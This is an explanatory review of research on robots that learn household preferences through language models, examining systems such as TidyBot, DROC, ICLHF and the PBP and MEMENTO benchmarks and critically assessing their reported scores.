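# Teaching robots what people prefer with language models: completing a task and meeting human expectations

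## What it means for a robot to meet a person's expectations

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language can often complete the task they are given, but doing it the way the person wanted is a separate problem. Roboticists have increasingly turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots, to solve it. People express many of their preferences in words, and a language model can turn those words into something a robot can act on.

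Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a robot to put the mug on the table. The robot could do any of these things:

- It sets the mug down just inside the nearest edge. This is the quickest option, and a person living alone might never notice. The parent of a toddler would.
- It sets the mug upside down. Some people keep clean mugs that way so that dust stays out. Someone standing there with a coffee pot has to turn it over.
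- It puts the mug in the middle of the table, on top of a letter.
- It moves a laptop aside to make room first. Some owners would be grateful, and others don't want a robot touching the laptop at all.
- It carries the mug with two fingers inside the rim and then places it perfectly.
- It swings the mug across at full speed, close to the face of a person who is sitting down.

The mug ends up on the table all six times. Task success means that the robot reached the stated goal, no matter how it did so, so all six count as successes. The task success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, which here would be 100%. It is the number that robotics papers report most often.

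### Goals, preferences and constraints

The goal is the state of the world that the instruction specifies, such as a particular mug being on a particular table. A preference is how a particular person wants the robot to reach that goal when there are several ways to do it. For example, one person might want the mug placed rim up and another rim down, and neither is wrong.

A constraint rules out options regardless of who is asking. Some constraints are physical. If dishes cover the middle of the table, the robot cannot put the mug there, however much the owner wants it to. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, built a table-tidying system that considers both preferences and physical constraints, because a robot that considers only preferences makes unrealistic plans and one that considers only physics disappoints people.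 Other constraints concern safety. The robot should not carry a mug of boiling tea over a child's head, even if the owner likes quick service.

A robot should handle preferences and safety constraints differently. It can trade one preference against another, or drop one when the owner changes their mind. It should not relax a safety constraint to work faster, and the owner cannot always waive the constraint, because it also protects the child.

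These categories are not always easy to separate. A peanut allergy is particular to one person, much like a preference, but serving that person peanuts is a safety failure. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of safety semantic because it depends on what objects and situations mean. The paper also describes a robot that picks up a bag of chips but grips it so hard that it crushes them. The robot has technically succeeded without hurting anybody, but few people would accept the result. Wanting the chips intact is best thought of as a preference that nearly everyone shares. A manufacturer can train all its robots to follow a shared preference before the robots leave the factory, but the right place for the mug depends on the household.

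### Why instructions leave things out

People rarely spell out everything they want, even to each other, and they have good reason not to, so a brief instruction to a robot isn't necessarily the person's mistake. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation and the linguist George Zipf's principle of least effort. On this view, speakers say only what their listeners can't work out for themselves. "Put the mug on the table" is enough between two people who have shared a kitchen for years, but a new guest would need more detail or would ask. A new robot is closer to the guest, but its owner may well give it the same short instructions they would give a housemate.

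A robot can fill some of the gaps from general knowledge. Sinha and colleagues point out that a request to clean the kitchen carries an unspoken expectation that the robot will not mix bleach and ammonia. A language model has a fair chance of avoiding this mistake because its training text often explains the danger. General knowledge is much less help with where a particular family keeps its mugs or which pans it insists on washing by hand. Xu and colleagues argue that current systems make such choices from generic assumptions instead of evidence about the person they serve.

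In one check, researchers had several language models plan household tasks in a simulator from instructions such as "prepare an apple", and used a rule to test whether each plan addressed the stated objective. Every model passed more than 95% of the time, including Llama 3 8B, which is small by current standards. The check covered only plans, so it doesn't show whether a robot could physically carry them out. Still, it suggests that at the planning stage models seldom miss the literal request, and that most of the remaining difficulty lies in what the request leaves out.

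The robot could also ask questions, which helps, but each one takes some of the person's attention. Someone who has to specify which fruit to use, whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it may save little effort compared with preparing the apple themselves. A harder problem is that the person may not have an answer ready. Xu and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, among others, on how people construct or reveal their preferences when they choose. For example, someone who has never thought about which way mug handles should point may find they have a firm opinion when they see one pointing the wrong way.

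People may form preferences in response to the options they are offered. That is a reason for a robot to learn from what people do, accept and correct, and to rely less on a questionnaire filled in on the first day. It is also a reason to be cautious about the preferences the robot records, since different options might have produced different ones.

### Three kinds of expectation

A person has preferences about the mug and also makes assumptions about what the robot understands, will do next and is able to do. "Cognitive expectations" is a convenient label for these assumptions, though it is not an established technical term. The adjective echoes Li and colleagues, who wrote that "merely completing tasks is insufficient for cognitive robots" and that such robots should learn human preferences and apply them in future situations. The label is broader than their remark, which concerns preferences.

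The expectation closest to their concern is about choices the owner leaves unstated. The owner assumes the robot will put the mug rim up and clear of the letter, because anyone who knew the household would. When the robot gets this wrong, the remedy is to give it information about the owner.

People also form expectations about what the robot will do next. Someone at the table sees the arm start to move, guesses where it is going, and reaches for the sugar based on that guess. If the arm takes an odd route, the two may collide, or the person may flinch and stop trusting the robot, even if the mug arrives in the right place. Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied this for years under names such as legibility and predictability. Sinha and colleagues observe that developers train most of today's large robot models for task performance and not for how people perceive the resulting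 behaviour.

The remaining expectation is about the robot's ability. The owner may assume that the robot can tell a full mug from an empty one, or that it will understand "no, the other table". Overestimating the robot leads to spilled tea, while underestimating it leads the owner to hover over a job that the robot could have done alone. Much of the information needed to correct these expectations has to come from the robot. Sinha and colleagues suggest that robots could help people form accurate mental models of their behaviour by explaining their intended actions or asking when uncertain.

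A robot can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might remember exactly how its owner likes the mug and still move in a way that makes visitors nervous.

### Planners and vision-language-action models

How much of this a person can influence depends on how the robot works. Two designs recur in the research.

In one approach, a language model acts as a planner. It receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and produces a sequence of steps. Li and colleagues distinguish two forms of output. The model may choose from a fixed list of actions, such as "pick up" and "put on", or it may write computer code that calls the robot's functions or states an objective for it to pursue. The plan for the mug could be as short as two steps, picking it up and putting it on the table. Other software then carries out the steps, working out where the fingers go and what path the arm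 takes.

A person can influence a planner by adding a note to its prompt, such as "keep mugs away from the edge", which the next plan can take into account. This is in-context learning, which means adapting a language model through examples and notes in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). The note takes effect at once, and the owner can read it and delete it. However, it can only change what the commands in the plan can express. A note about which way the handle should point has no effect if the "put on" command has no setting for orientation. Similarly, the step "pick up the bag of chips" can be correct and the robot can still crush the chips, because the software that carries out the step may never receive the note.

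The other design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a single model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, typically as a rapid stream of small adjustments to the arm and gripper. The model's output includes grip and speed, so training can shape them directly. But a basic VLA produces no written plan that the owner can inspect or edit. Adding "gently" to the instruction helps only if training has connected that word with gentler movements. To reliably change how the robot performs a task, someone usually has to provide demonstrations or judgements of its behaviour and train the model further, which most owners can't easily do.

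Many systems combine the designs, with a language model choosing each step and a VLA carrying it out. The owner can read the chosen steps, but this is not a complete check. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot may generate a sensible-sounding plan and then take actions that contradict it.

### Training on human judgements

Four terms from machine learning come up whenever researchers train a robot on what people want.

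A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. The six ways of delivering the mug are six trajectories, and people care about differences in both how they end and what happens along the way.

A policy is the rule that determines a robot's next action from what the robot observes. In current systems it is usually a trained neural network, such as a VLA. Changing how a robot habitually behaves generally means changing its policy or the information the policy receives.

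A reward function scores behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to raise its scores. If the function gives one point when the mug is on the table and nothing otherwise, all six trajectories earn the same point, so training does not favour the considerate ones. An engineer can add terms for speed or distance from the edge, but has to think of each term and decide how much it counts. Some researchers instead have a language model translate a person's stated wishes into a reward function. Li and colleagues doubt that this suits varied preferences, because the reward signal has to be closely tied to the goal of a specific task.

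Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward function from people's judgements. In the common version, people pick the better of two attempts. Developers fit a reward function that agrees with those choices as far as possible, then train the policy to score well on it. This is useful because people can recognise a good delivery of a mug without being able to write down what made it good. Chatbot developers have used the method widely.

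Li and colleagues object that learning from comparisons takes a large amount of human labelling, so the result reflects shared preferences more than individual ones. This is a weakness for a household robot. If half the raters like the mug's handle on the left and half like it on the right, the fitted reward function scores the two about equally, and each owner gets whichever the policy happens to produce. The method should work well for avoiding crushed chips, which nearly all the raters would reject. Fitting a separate reward function for each owner would avoid the averaging, but every owner would have to make a great many comparisons.

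### Home robots in late 2026

People can already order a humanoid robot for the home, but it still needs human help with much of the housework. 1X's $20,000 NEO can open doors, fetch objects and switch on lights by itself, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. For chores it has not learned, such as laundry, the owner schedules a remote operator, according to 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*. NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a 2025 Wall Street Journal trial, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2025).

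Before the first deliveries to private homes, Notebookcheck reported that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human assistance at launch, so buyers had little basis for judging what the robot could do alone. When an operator takes over, a stranger decides where the mug goes, using their own common sense. According to Компьютерра, each such session also serves as a training example. The model may therefore learn the operator's habits with mugs before it learns the owner's.

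## A table-tidying robot that learns from corrections

A language model can turn a handful of examples into a rule about where an owner likes things. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used this ability in a robot that picks objects up off the floor and puts them away. The owner types a few examples, such as that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer and dark purple shirts go in the closet. The model summarises these as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes go in the closet, then applies it to clothes the owner never mentioned. Across 96 written scenarios, the model chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. Accuracy fell to 78.5% when it had the same examples but didn't summarise them, and to 45.6% when it had no examples and relied on common sense. The physical robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly.

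The most common flaw was a summary that only repeated the owner's examples, which helps little with a new object. Accuracy also depends on the test. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a variant of TidyBot using the newer GPT-4 matched the target placement for only 44% of objects on a different benchmark.

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, a system that lets people correct a robot while it works. DROC uses GPT-4 to work out whether a correction concerns the plan ("You should open the drawer first") or a movement ("Move a little bit to the right"), and to save whatever may be useful later. If a user tells the robot, as it puts scissors away, that stationery belongs in the white drawer, it can apply that when the user later asks it to clean the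 table. On new tasks that depended on a user's preference, the robot needed 0.5 corrections on average, compared with 1 when the system stored old plans without extracting the lesson. The trials were small, and three of the authors gave all the corrections about movements.

In August 2025, Li and colleagues published In-Context Learning from Human Feedback (ICLHF), a method that builds on DROC and TidyBot. The robot takes corrections during ordinary use, as in DROC, and uses a language model to generalise from them, as in TidyBot. ICLHF also checks whether the arrangement the owner wants is physically possible. "In situ" in the paper's title, a phrase also used in an earlier study of value alignment between people and robots, means that the robot learns on the spot.

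### How a preference passes through the system

ICLHF runs two loops, one that gives the planner the owner's wishes and one that reports physical failures to it. For example, in one preference from the ICLHF benchmark, the owner wants everything laid flat on the table and not stacked.

Suppose the table holds some books, two bowls and a box of tissues, and the robot has stacked the books. An owner who doesn't want them stacked can say so or move the top book beside the others. If the owner moves the book, the language model writes a preference that would explain how the relationships between the objects changed.

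That note goes into the prompt for the next plan. The planner, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first sorts the objects into groups (here books, bowls and tissues), then decides where the groups should go relative to each other. Finally, it arranges the objects within each group, using set actions such as "put on", "put in" and "open". The note should make it put every object directly on the table, when it might well have stacked the books again and nested the bowls otherwise.

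The planner's output includes a scene graph, in which each object is a node and each link records a relationship, such as a book resting on the table. The graph has no coordinates, so a pose optimiser works out a position and rotation for every object.

Jiao, Niu and colleagues (2022) developed the original version of this optimiser in *Sequential Manipulation Planning on Scene Graph*. It gives each pair of objects a penalty of max(0, 1 − s/d), where s is the gap between them and d is a chosen safety distance. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches d, and at least 1 if the objects collide. The optimiser repeatedly pushes objects apart, harder where the penalty is larger, and adds random movement to avoid getting stuck in a poor arrangement.

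Li and colleagues added terms that pull the objects into a compact area and line them up with one another. They regard these as preferences that most people share. That may be true, but they don't describe a way for an owner to turn the terms off, so someone who likes things spread out could still get a neat cluster.

Other software then plans the arm's movements, and the robot carries them out. If something goes wrong, such as the robot trying to put a bowl into a closed cupboard or knocking over the tissues, the planner receives a description of the failure in words. It finds the relationship in the scene graph that caused the problem and rewrites the plan, taking the neighbouring relationships into account. The simulator provides these descriptions in simulated runs, but in a real room people watching the robot speak or type them, so an owner may have to report collisions as well as preferences.

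When the notes about the owner reach the maximum length the language model can accept, the model infers broader traits from them. For example, "lay the books flat" and "don't nest the bowls" might become "dislikes stacks". The broader note takes less space and can guide tasks the owner has never commented on, but it can also apply where it shouldn't. Someone who wants books laid flat on a table may be happy with a stack of plates in a cupboard. None of the reported experiments tests this condensing step by itself.

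Even a single summary can slightly change a person's meaning. On Li and colleagues' conference poster, a person explains that everything should come in pairs, so a plate should hold either two things or none. The planner summarizes this as a preference for objects in pairs, "especially on containers". The model added the emphasis on containers, though it's a reasonable guess from the example.

### Text in place of a numerical reward

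An ordinary reward function, R: S × A → ℝ, takes a state and an action and returns a real number. In ICLHF, the reward function takes the same inputs but returns text.

Li and colleagues chose text because they think a single number is a poor way to describe both physical constraints and human preferences. Suppose the robot knocks over a bowl while stacking two books. If the planner received a score of −2, it could learn only that something went wrong. Feedback such as "the bowl fell over, and I'd rather you didn't stack the books" would also let it learn what to change.

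Researchers who train language models have made a similar case. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) argues that compressing a detailed critique into one number can lose useful information, and its method uses the written critique in training. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes training a model directly on the feedback. Both methods change the model's weights, whereas ICLHF changes only the prompt, so the robot loses what it has learned about its owner if the notes are lost.

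The text is a reward only in a loose sense, because nothing in ICLHF maximises it. The planner uses it to make a new plan, and any improvement depends on how well the language model interprets it. With a numerical reward, an engineer could penalise every collision more heavily than any unwanted stack. In a prompt, the complaints about the bowl and the books are both sentences, and the model has to infer which matters more. The pose optimiser still uses numbers, and it can catch some collisions that the planner has missed.

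### When a preference conflicts with the available space

Laying everything flat takes up more of the table than stacking. If the table is crowded, the robot may have trouble fitting everything while following the preference.

Preferences can also make a task physically easier. Li and colleagues say the flat-on-the-table preference does this because the robot doesn't have to build stacks. Their default preference for unloading a car makes the task harder, because putting everything in the same container rules out most of the arrangements that would otherwise work.

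To test how ICLHF handles such conflicts, the researchers ran it in simulated homes with 5 to 15 objects and compared it with two partial versions, one that considered only physical constraints and one that considered only preferences. They also combined three preferences in a single room: lay things flat on the table, keep anything unrelated to sleep off the bed, and put things in one place to avoid a second trip. Each partial version fell short on whichever of the two it ignored. The researchers concluded that only the full system handled both, and illustrated this with scores and images from selected scenes.

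However, they had chosen each default preference so that at least one arrangement would satisfy it. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what the robot does when the table is too small, and ICLHF has no stated rule for what to give up. In a real home, it would often make sense for the robot to tell the owner that there isn't room and ask which things can be stacked.

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) makes the priority explicit for a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. It defines the robot's task as finding the plan that best fits the owner's preference among the plans that cause no collisions. In one trial, the language model proposed putting a pineapple and a red bell pepper together on the left of the bottom shelf. This matched the preference, but a geometric check found room for only one of them. Given this feedback, the model moved the pepper to the top shelf, which the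 preference also allowed.

Wang and colleagues tested their system in only nine real-robot scenarios, three of them hard. In the hard scenarios, 96.0% of objects had a collision-free place and 89.0% had a place that fitted the preference the system had inferred. They caution that their planner is still not guaranteed to respect every physical constraint.

### What the ICLHF scores measure

The ICLHF benchmark contains 15 household activities in 22 scenarios, with 1,596 objects in total. The activities involve tidying, cleaning, packing or unpacking, and loading or unloading. Li and colleagues took them from BEHAVIOR-1K, a larger collection based on surveys of what people need done at home.

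The object counts are hard to reconcile. The paper gives averages of 14 to 21 objects for the four types of activity, so 22 scenarios would contain fewer than 500 objects. The same table has a column headed "Amount", with unexplained figures from 80 to 150.

The main test of preference learning used simulated tables with 5 to 10 objects. For comparison, Li and colleagues removed the parts of the prompt about learning preferences. They ran the test once with plain boxes and cylinders and once with everyday objects.

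| Score | Boxes and cylinders, with in-context learning | Boxes and cylinders, without | Everyday objects, with in-context learning | Everyday objects, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Preference application | 85.48 | 66.67 | 93.33 | 89.02 |
| Plan feasibility | 12.98 | 8.44 | 26.45 | 10.74 |

The preference learning score compares the sentence the model wrote with the correct one. Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 for a perfect match. A score of 0.86 therefore doesn't mean that the system learned 86% of the preferences. The score may also be too high, because "stack identical objects" and "never stack identical objects" share most of their words and can get a high similarity score despite having opposite meanings.

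Preference application measures whether the robot's arrangements in new scenes follow the preference. Participants saw an image of the final arrangement and rated from 0 to 10 how well it matched a preference they had been given. Li and colleagues averaged this rating with a score calculated from features of the arrangement, which they weighted to suit each preference. They don't give the number of participants or explain how two scores out of 10 produced figures such as 93.33, which are probably on a scale of 0 to 100.

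Plan feasibility measures whether a plan makes logical sense and uses the correct format, and whether the robot could physically carry it out. The paper gives no unit for the score, but it is probably a percentage, so a score of 26.45 would mean that roughly one plan in four was feasible. The score can't be the number of workable steps, because the plans that scored 26.45 had an average length of only 12.32.

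With everyday objects, in-context learning more than doubled the preference learning score but raised the application score by only about four points. The preference in this test was not to stack identical objects, and the model may often avoid that anyway. This would explain how it could score 89.02 on application when the preferences it wrote down barely resembled the correct ones. Common sense helps less with boxes and cylinders, where the preference was to mix the two shapes or keep them apart depending on the number of each. In-context learning raised the application score by almost 19 points in that test, which is better evidence that the system had learned something. Li and colleagues noticed that language models already encode many common preferences, and chose more distinctive ones for their later simulations.

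### High application scores beside low feasibility

The arrangements scored 93.33 for following preferences, which seems odd if only a quarter of the plans were feasible. The explanation depends on which arrangements the participants saw, and the paper doesn't specify this.

The raters may have judged only the plans that worked. If so, the score leaves out most of the attempts, and perhaps one attempt in four would end with a table the owner liked. Or the raters may have seen pictures of the arrangement each plan was meant to produce. The score would then show that the planner usually chose a suitable goal, whether or not the robot could achieve it. Either way, an owner does not have a 93% chance of finding the table tidied to their liking.

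As the number of objects grew, the planner's logic became much less reliable and it contradicted itself more often. Trying to satisfy a preference could also spoil a plan, because without in-context learning the model often invented actions the robot didn't have. The examples in the prompt probably helped by showing the model how to express a preference through the available actions.

The feasibility scores may describe the planner's first attempts, before any feedback about failures. If so, the complete system should do better, since it can revise a plan that doesn't work. A failed attempt in simulation only uses a little computing time, but in a kitchen it might break a bowl.

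### Placing objects without collisions

Li and colleagues also tested whether a language model could choose the exact positions itself. They used LLM-GROP, a method from *Task and Motion Planning with Large Language Models for Object Rearrangement* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which prompts the model for details such as how many centimetres to the left of a plate a fork should go. With 3 to 5 objects on a dining table, LLM-GROP placed everything without a collision 56.67% of the time, compared with 100% for the pose optimiser.

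The optimiser had an advantage because it is designed to avoid collisions. It also scored higher on how neatly the objects lined up, 7.04 to 5.45 out of 10, but Li and colleagues had built that measure into it too.

The comparison may be unfair to LLM-GROP as well. Ding and colleagues had warned that the model's distances don't account for an object's size or shape, so their full method samples positions around the model's suggestions and rejects any where objects overlap or extend beyond the table. It's unclear whether the version in the ICLHF test included this step. If it did, a failure rate of more than 40% with so few objects is surprising.

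Still, the result supports having a language model decide what belongs where and geometric software find the coordinates. But the software can't make up for a bad decision by the model, and a table without collisions can still be badly organised. In *TidyFlow* (2026), a comparison of tabletop arrangement methods, the method with the most geometrically valid layouts grouped objects poorly by function in the examples shown.

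### Limits of the evidence

GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than two years old when the ICLHF paper appeared, and current models are far more capable. They would probably produce feasible plans much more often, and researchers have since tested newer models on inferring preferences from behaviour. We can't tell from the published scores whether a better model would benefit less from in-context learning, or more because it makes better use of its notes.

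ICLHF also learns only preferences about the final arrangement. It could learn not to put a mug on a letter, but it couldn't learn to keep its fingers away from the mug's rim, because the motion planner never receives the notes.

The researchers also wrote the default preferences themselves, and participants judged how well an image matched a preference they had been given, rather than whether the robot had arranged a table the way they liked it. Wu and colleagues ran a larger study in which 40 people also judged placements against someone else's listed preferences. They favoured TidyBot's placements in 46.9% of comparisons and those of the strongest alternative in 19.1%, with the rest tied.

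Finally, Li and colleagues tried ICLHF on a real robot arm. The robot first tidied a table without considering preferences, then adjusted after a person stated some, and later applied what it had learned to a new scene. The paper includes photographs of the results but doesn't report the number of trials, success rate or preference score for this experiment. The system can therefore run on a physical robot, but how often it would fail is unknown.

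## Inferring and remembering preferences that the user does not state

Correcting a robot takes effort, and an owner in a hurry may just move a misplaced mug and say nothing. A household robot could also learn by watching its owner, which takes none of the owner's time. It might see which cupboard the glasses go in, or that the owner always rinses fruit before eating it.

Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who comes home hungry and asks for something to eat. A robot that knows nothing about the person has to ask about each detail. But if the robot has watched this person come home before, and each time they took a piece of fruit to the sink and then to the table, it could bring a washed apple to the table without asking.

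To follow a preference that the user has not stated, a robot has to infer it from what it saw and remember it when it becomes relevant. Researchers have built a separate test for each ability, both in simulated homes.

### Working out a preference from three recordings

Xu and colleagues' benchmark, Preference-based Planning (PBP), contains 290 preferences at three levels:

- 75 concern a single action, such as whether to fill a glass halfway or to the top.
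- 135 concern where things go and how to handle a type of object, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge.
- 80 concern the order of several jobs, such as cleaning the surfaces before putting anything on them.

The main experiments cover only placement and ordering, so they don't show whether a model could learn how full someone likes their glass.

Each of PBP's 5,000 test groups gives the model three recordings of a simulated user doing household tasks, followed by a short instruction in a new scene. No labels explain what the user prefers. The recordings contain more than one pattern, and the model has to decide which one matters for the new instruction.

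In one example, the user puts an orange, an apple, a banana and a strawberry on the bed. The user also puts a DVD and a pen on tables, a sandwich on the countertop and a textbook on a bookshelf. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. The user's choices fit an unusual rule, that fruit goes on the bed. The older model GPT-4.1 followed this rule, but Llama 3 8B put the pencil on the bed along with the fruit.

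Some models received the recordings as video. Others received a written description of each scene and a list of the user's actions, so they did not have to recognise what was happening in the video. A robot in a real kitchen would have to do this using its cameras.

Xu and colleagues compared three ways of getting from the recordings to a plan:

- The model writes a plan straight from the recordings.
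- The model states the preference it has inferred, then plans from that statement. The planning prompt leaves out the recordings, so any mistake in the statement carries through to the plan.
- The researchers give the model the true preference, and it only has to plan.

Giving the model the true preference shows how well it plans when it doesn't have to infer the preference. If the model does worse when it infers and states the preference itself, the extra error should come from inferring the wrong one.

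### Counting the steps between two plans

The researchers scored each plan by its edit distance from a reference plan that follows the user's preference. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of steps that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one plan into the other.

Suppose the user goes to the fridge, takes an apple, goes to the sink, washes the apple, cuts it and serves it. A plan that skips only "go to sink" and "wash" still satisfies the instruction to prepare an apple, but its edit distance from the user's sequence is 2. An identical plan would score 0.

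For longer plans, a computer works up from the beginning of each one. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i steps of one plan and the first j steps of the other, then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if step i of one plan matches step j of the other, and 1 if it doesn't. The three options are to remove a step, to add one, and to keep or replace one. The distance from an empty plan is simply the number of steps in the other plan.

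This score detects the unwashed apple, which a check of the literal instruction would miss. But it weights every step equally. Forgetting to wash the fruit carries a two-point penalty, the same as a harmless detour of two steps.

### What stating the preference changes

All the language models met the literal instruction more than 95% of the time in the check described earlier, but their plans were often far from what the user would have done. The table gives the average edit distance for two of the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro received video, and GPT-5.5 received the written version.

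| How the model got the preference | Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordering | GPT-5.5, placement | GPT-5.5, ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned straight from the recordings | 8.72 | 24.51 | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| Stated the preference first | 4.28 | 12.57 | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| Received the true preference | 0.16 | 10.24 | 0.14 | 9.77 |

The average reference plan had 15.80 steps for placement tasks and 35.87 for ordering tasks. When Gemini planned directly from the recordings, its error on placement tasks was therefore more than half the length of the average plan. Having Gemini write out the preference before planning halved that error, and giving it the true preference almost eliminated it.

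Much of this improvement seems to come from inferring the preference, even without writing it down. In another test, the researchers told Gemini to work out the user's preference but write only the plan. Its placement error fell from 8.72 to 4.56, nearly as low as when it wrote the preference down. Writing it down helped more with ordering, where the error fell from 15.73 to about 12, and it also lets a person check the inferred preference.

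The comparison has a flaw, though, because the two prompts gave the model different information. When Xu and colleagues asked a model to state the preference, they listed all the possible preferences and told it to choose one. Their prompt for planning directly from the recordings did not include this list. Some of the gain may come from seeing the options, and nobody can give a household robot a complete list of what its owner might want.

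### How much the models learned about the user

GPT-5.5 identified the right preference 85.25% of the time with the three demonstrations and 50.36% of the time without them. The second figure is surprisingly high for a user the model has never observed. Most of that success came from placement preferences, which it identified correctly 82.01% of the time without demonstrations and 92.48% with them.

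A model given no information about the user scores 82%, which is higher than we would expect if people really differ in where they keep things. Perhaps many of the placement preferences in PBP match common sense, or perhaps the instruction and the objects in the scene rule out most of the list. Either way, the high placement score is weak evidence that the model can learn one person's particular preferences.

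Ordering preferences give better evidence that the model learns from demonstrations. GPT-5.5 named 18.71% of these preferences without demonstrations and 78.01% with them. A model can't tell from common sense whether someone tidies the room before or after eating, so GPT-5.5 must have learned most of these preferences from the demonstrations.

Gemini named only 57.69% of preferences overall. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extracting a preference from video. One comparison strongly supports this explanation, because Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, scored 70.08% when it read the recordings as text. However, Gemini scored only 23.10% without demonstrations, far below GPT-5.5, so trouble following the recordings can't be the whole explanation. Testing one model on both the video and text versions would have been cleaner. GPT-5.5 can accept video, but the researchers gave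 it only text.

They also tested whether a preference carried over to a different room. GPT-5.5 named 86.90% of ordering preferences when the demonstrations and the test shared a room and its objects, and 78.01% in a new scene. Gemini dropped further, from 68.21% to 52.10%. Both models lost less than three percentage points on placement preferences.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the video models had partly tied the preference to the look and layout of the room. Written descriptions leave out most of that, so a model given them has fewer irrelevant details to associate with the preference. This matters in a real home because an owner who moves the furniture would still expect the robot to remember what it has learned.

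### Whether inference is the bottleneck

The researchers conclude that current models fall short mainly at inferring preferences, and that planning is easier. Their placement results support this. GPT-5.5's error was 2.41 when it used the preference it had inferred and 0.14 when it was given the true one, so nearly all of the error came from inference.

The ordering results look different. Even with the true preference in its prompt, GPT-5.5's plan was still 9.77 steps from the reference plan. Having to infer the preference added 2.71 steps. On those figures, planning causes over three times as much error as inference.

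But some of that error may come from the scoring rather than the planning. PBP compares each plan with a single reference. The scoring allows swaps between interchangeable objects but otherwise enforces strict order in the ordering tasks, so it can penalise a plan that does everything the user wanted. For example, a user who wants the kitchen clean before dinner may not care whether the robot wipes the table or the counter first.

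There are signs of this problem in the scores. Given the true preference, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek v4-pro all had ordering errors between 9.17 and 10.24. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, already had an error of 10.31. If weak planning caused most of the error, better models should have reduced it by more than that. It seems more likely that they have reached a floor set by the reference plans. If so, inference could be the main problem for ordering as well.

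The paper doesn't settle this. Its measure of spread doesn't help either. It is supposedly the range over three runs, but one average of 0.16 has a spread of 1.82, and three non-negative scores with that average can't differ by more than 0.48. A more useful check would ignore the reference plan and test only whether the robot did the jobs in the order the user prefers.

PBP also makes one part of the problem easier than it would be in a home, because the researchers choose three relevant recordings for the model. A robot that had lived with someone for a year would need to find them among thousands of memories.

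### MEMENTO and the cost of relying on memory

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) introduced MEMENTO, a test of how well a robot uses its memories of a user. The study appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 but tested models from 2024, so its scores are best read as a record of how those models failed.

The test has two stages. In the first, the user gives the robot a complete instruction, such as to bring a cup and a dish from the kitchen table to the living room, and adds that this is their dinner setup. The robot carries out the task and stores a record. In the second, the scene and goal are the same, but the user asks only for "my dinner setup". Since nothing else has changed, any fall in the success rate should come from having to use memory.

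To prevent lucky guesses, the researchers placed similar objects near the ones the user meant, such as a red cup beside the correct blue one. They also gave the robot perfect perception and movement skills. Before each later task, software retrieved the five past episodes whose instructions were most similar to the new instruction, and the researchers made sure that these included the episode the robot needed.

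GPT-4o succeeded 95.0% of the time with full instructions. Its success rate fell to 85.1% when it needed one memory and 63.9% when it needed two, such as when the user mentioned two personal belongings in one request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded almost as often with full instructions, at 94.0%, but fell to 63.7% with one memory and 33.3% with two.

The sample for two memories had only 36 tasks. The comparison also favours GPT-4o, because the researchers removed 31 episodes that it had failed five times in a row, in case the tasks were faulty. Some probably were, but others may have been hard for GPT-4o.

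The remaining tasks were not too hard for people. Four undergraduates each tried 20 of them using the same five memories, and succeeded on all of them. GPT-4o succeeded on 22.0% of a separate set of 41 tasks that required three memories.

### When common sense overrides a habit

Models were fairly good at remembering what an object meant to the user, such as which cup was their favourite. They did much worse with routines, which involve several objects and places. Often the model followed common sense instead of the relevant memory, even though that memory was in the prompt.

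In one task, the user asked the robot to set things up for playtime. The prompt included a memory that this user keeps the toys on a bench, but the robot put them on the table in the TV room. The table would have been a good guess without the memory.

The same habit of guessing can produce a correct result. When another user asked for their "afternoon refresh setup", the model inferred that this probably meant a jug and a cup. This was right only because that user's routine happened to be common. Correct guesses and remembered preferences both count as successes, so the scores may overstate how much the models used their memories. Guessing also means that the robot would serve people with unusual habits less well.

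Models did worse when given more retrieved episodes. They relied more on common sense, especially for routines, even though the right episode was always among those retrieved.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o five episodes and asked which piece of personal knowledge an instruction depended on, it answered correctly 98.28% of the time. But it had trouble when it had to find that knowledge and plan a task at the same time.

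Models in PBP planned placement tasks almost perfectly once they knew the preference, but the prompt there stated the preference on its own, while in MEMENTO it appeared among five records of past tasks. Both findings suggest that a planner does better when its prompt states the relevant preference plainly.

### A separate profile of the user

MEMENTO tries to capture a user's unstated preferences in a profile stored separately from the records of past tasks. The profile is a graph with the user at the top, what the robot knows about them in the middle, and individual objects, places and actions at the bottom. Links between actions record their order, so the profile can represent a routine as well as a favourite cup.

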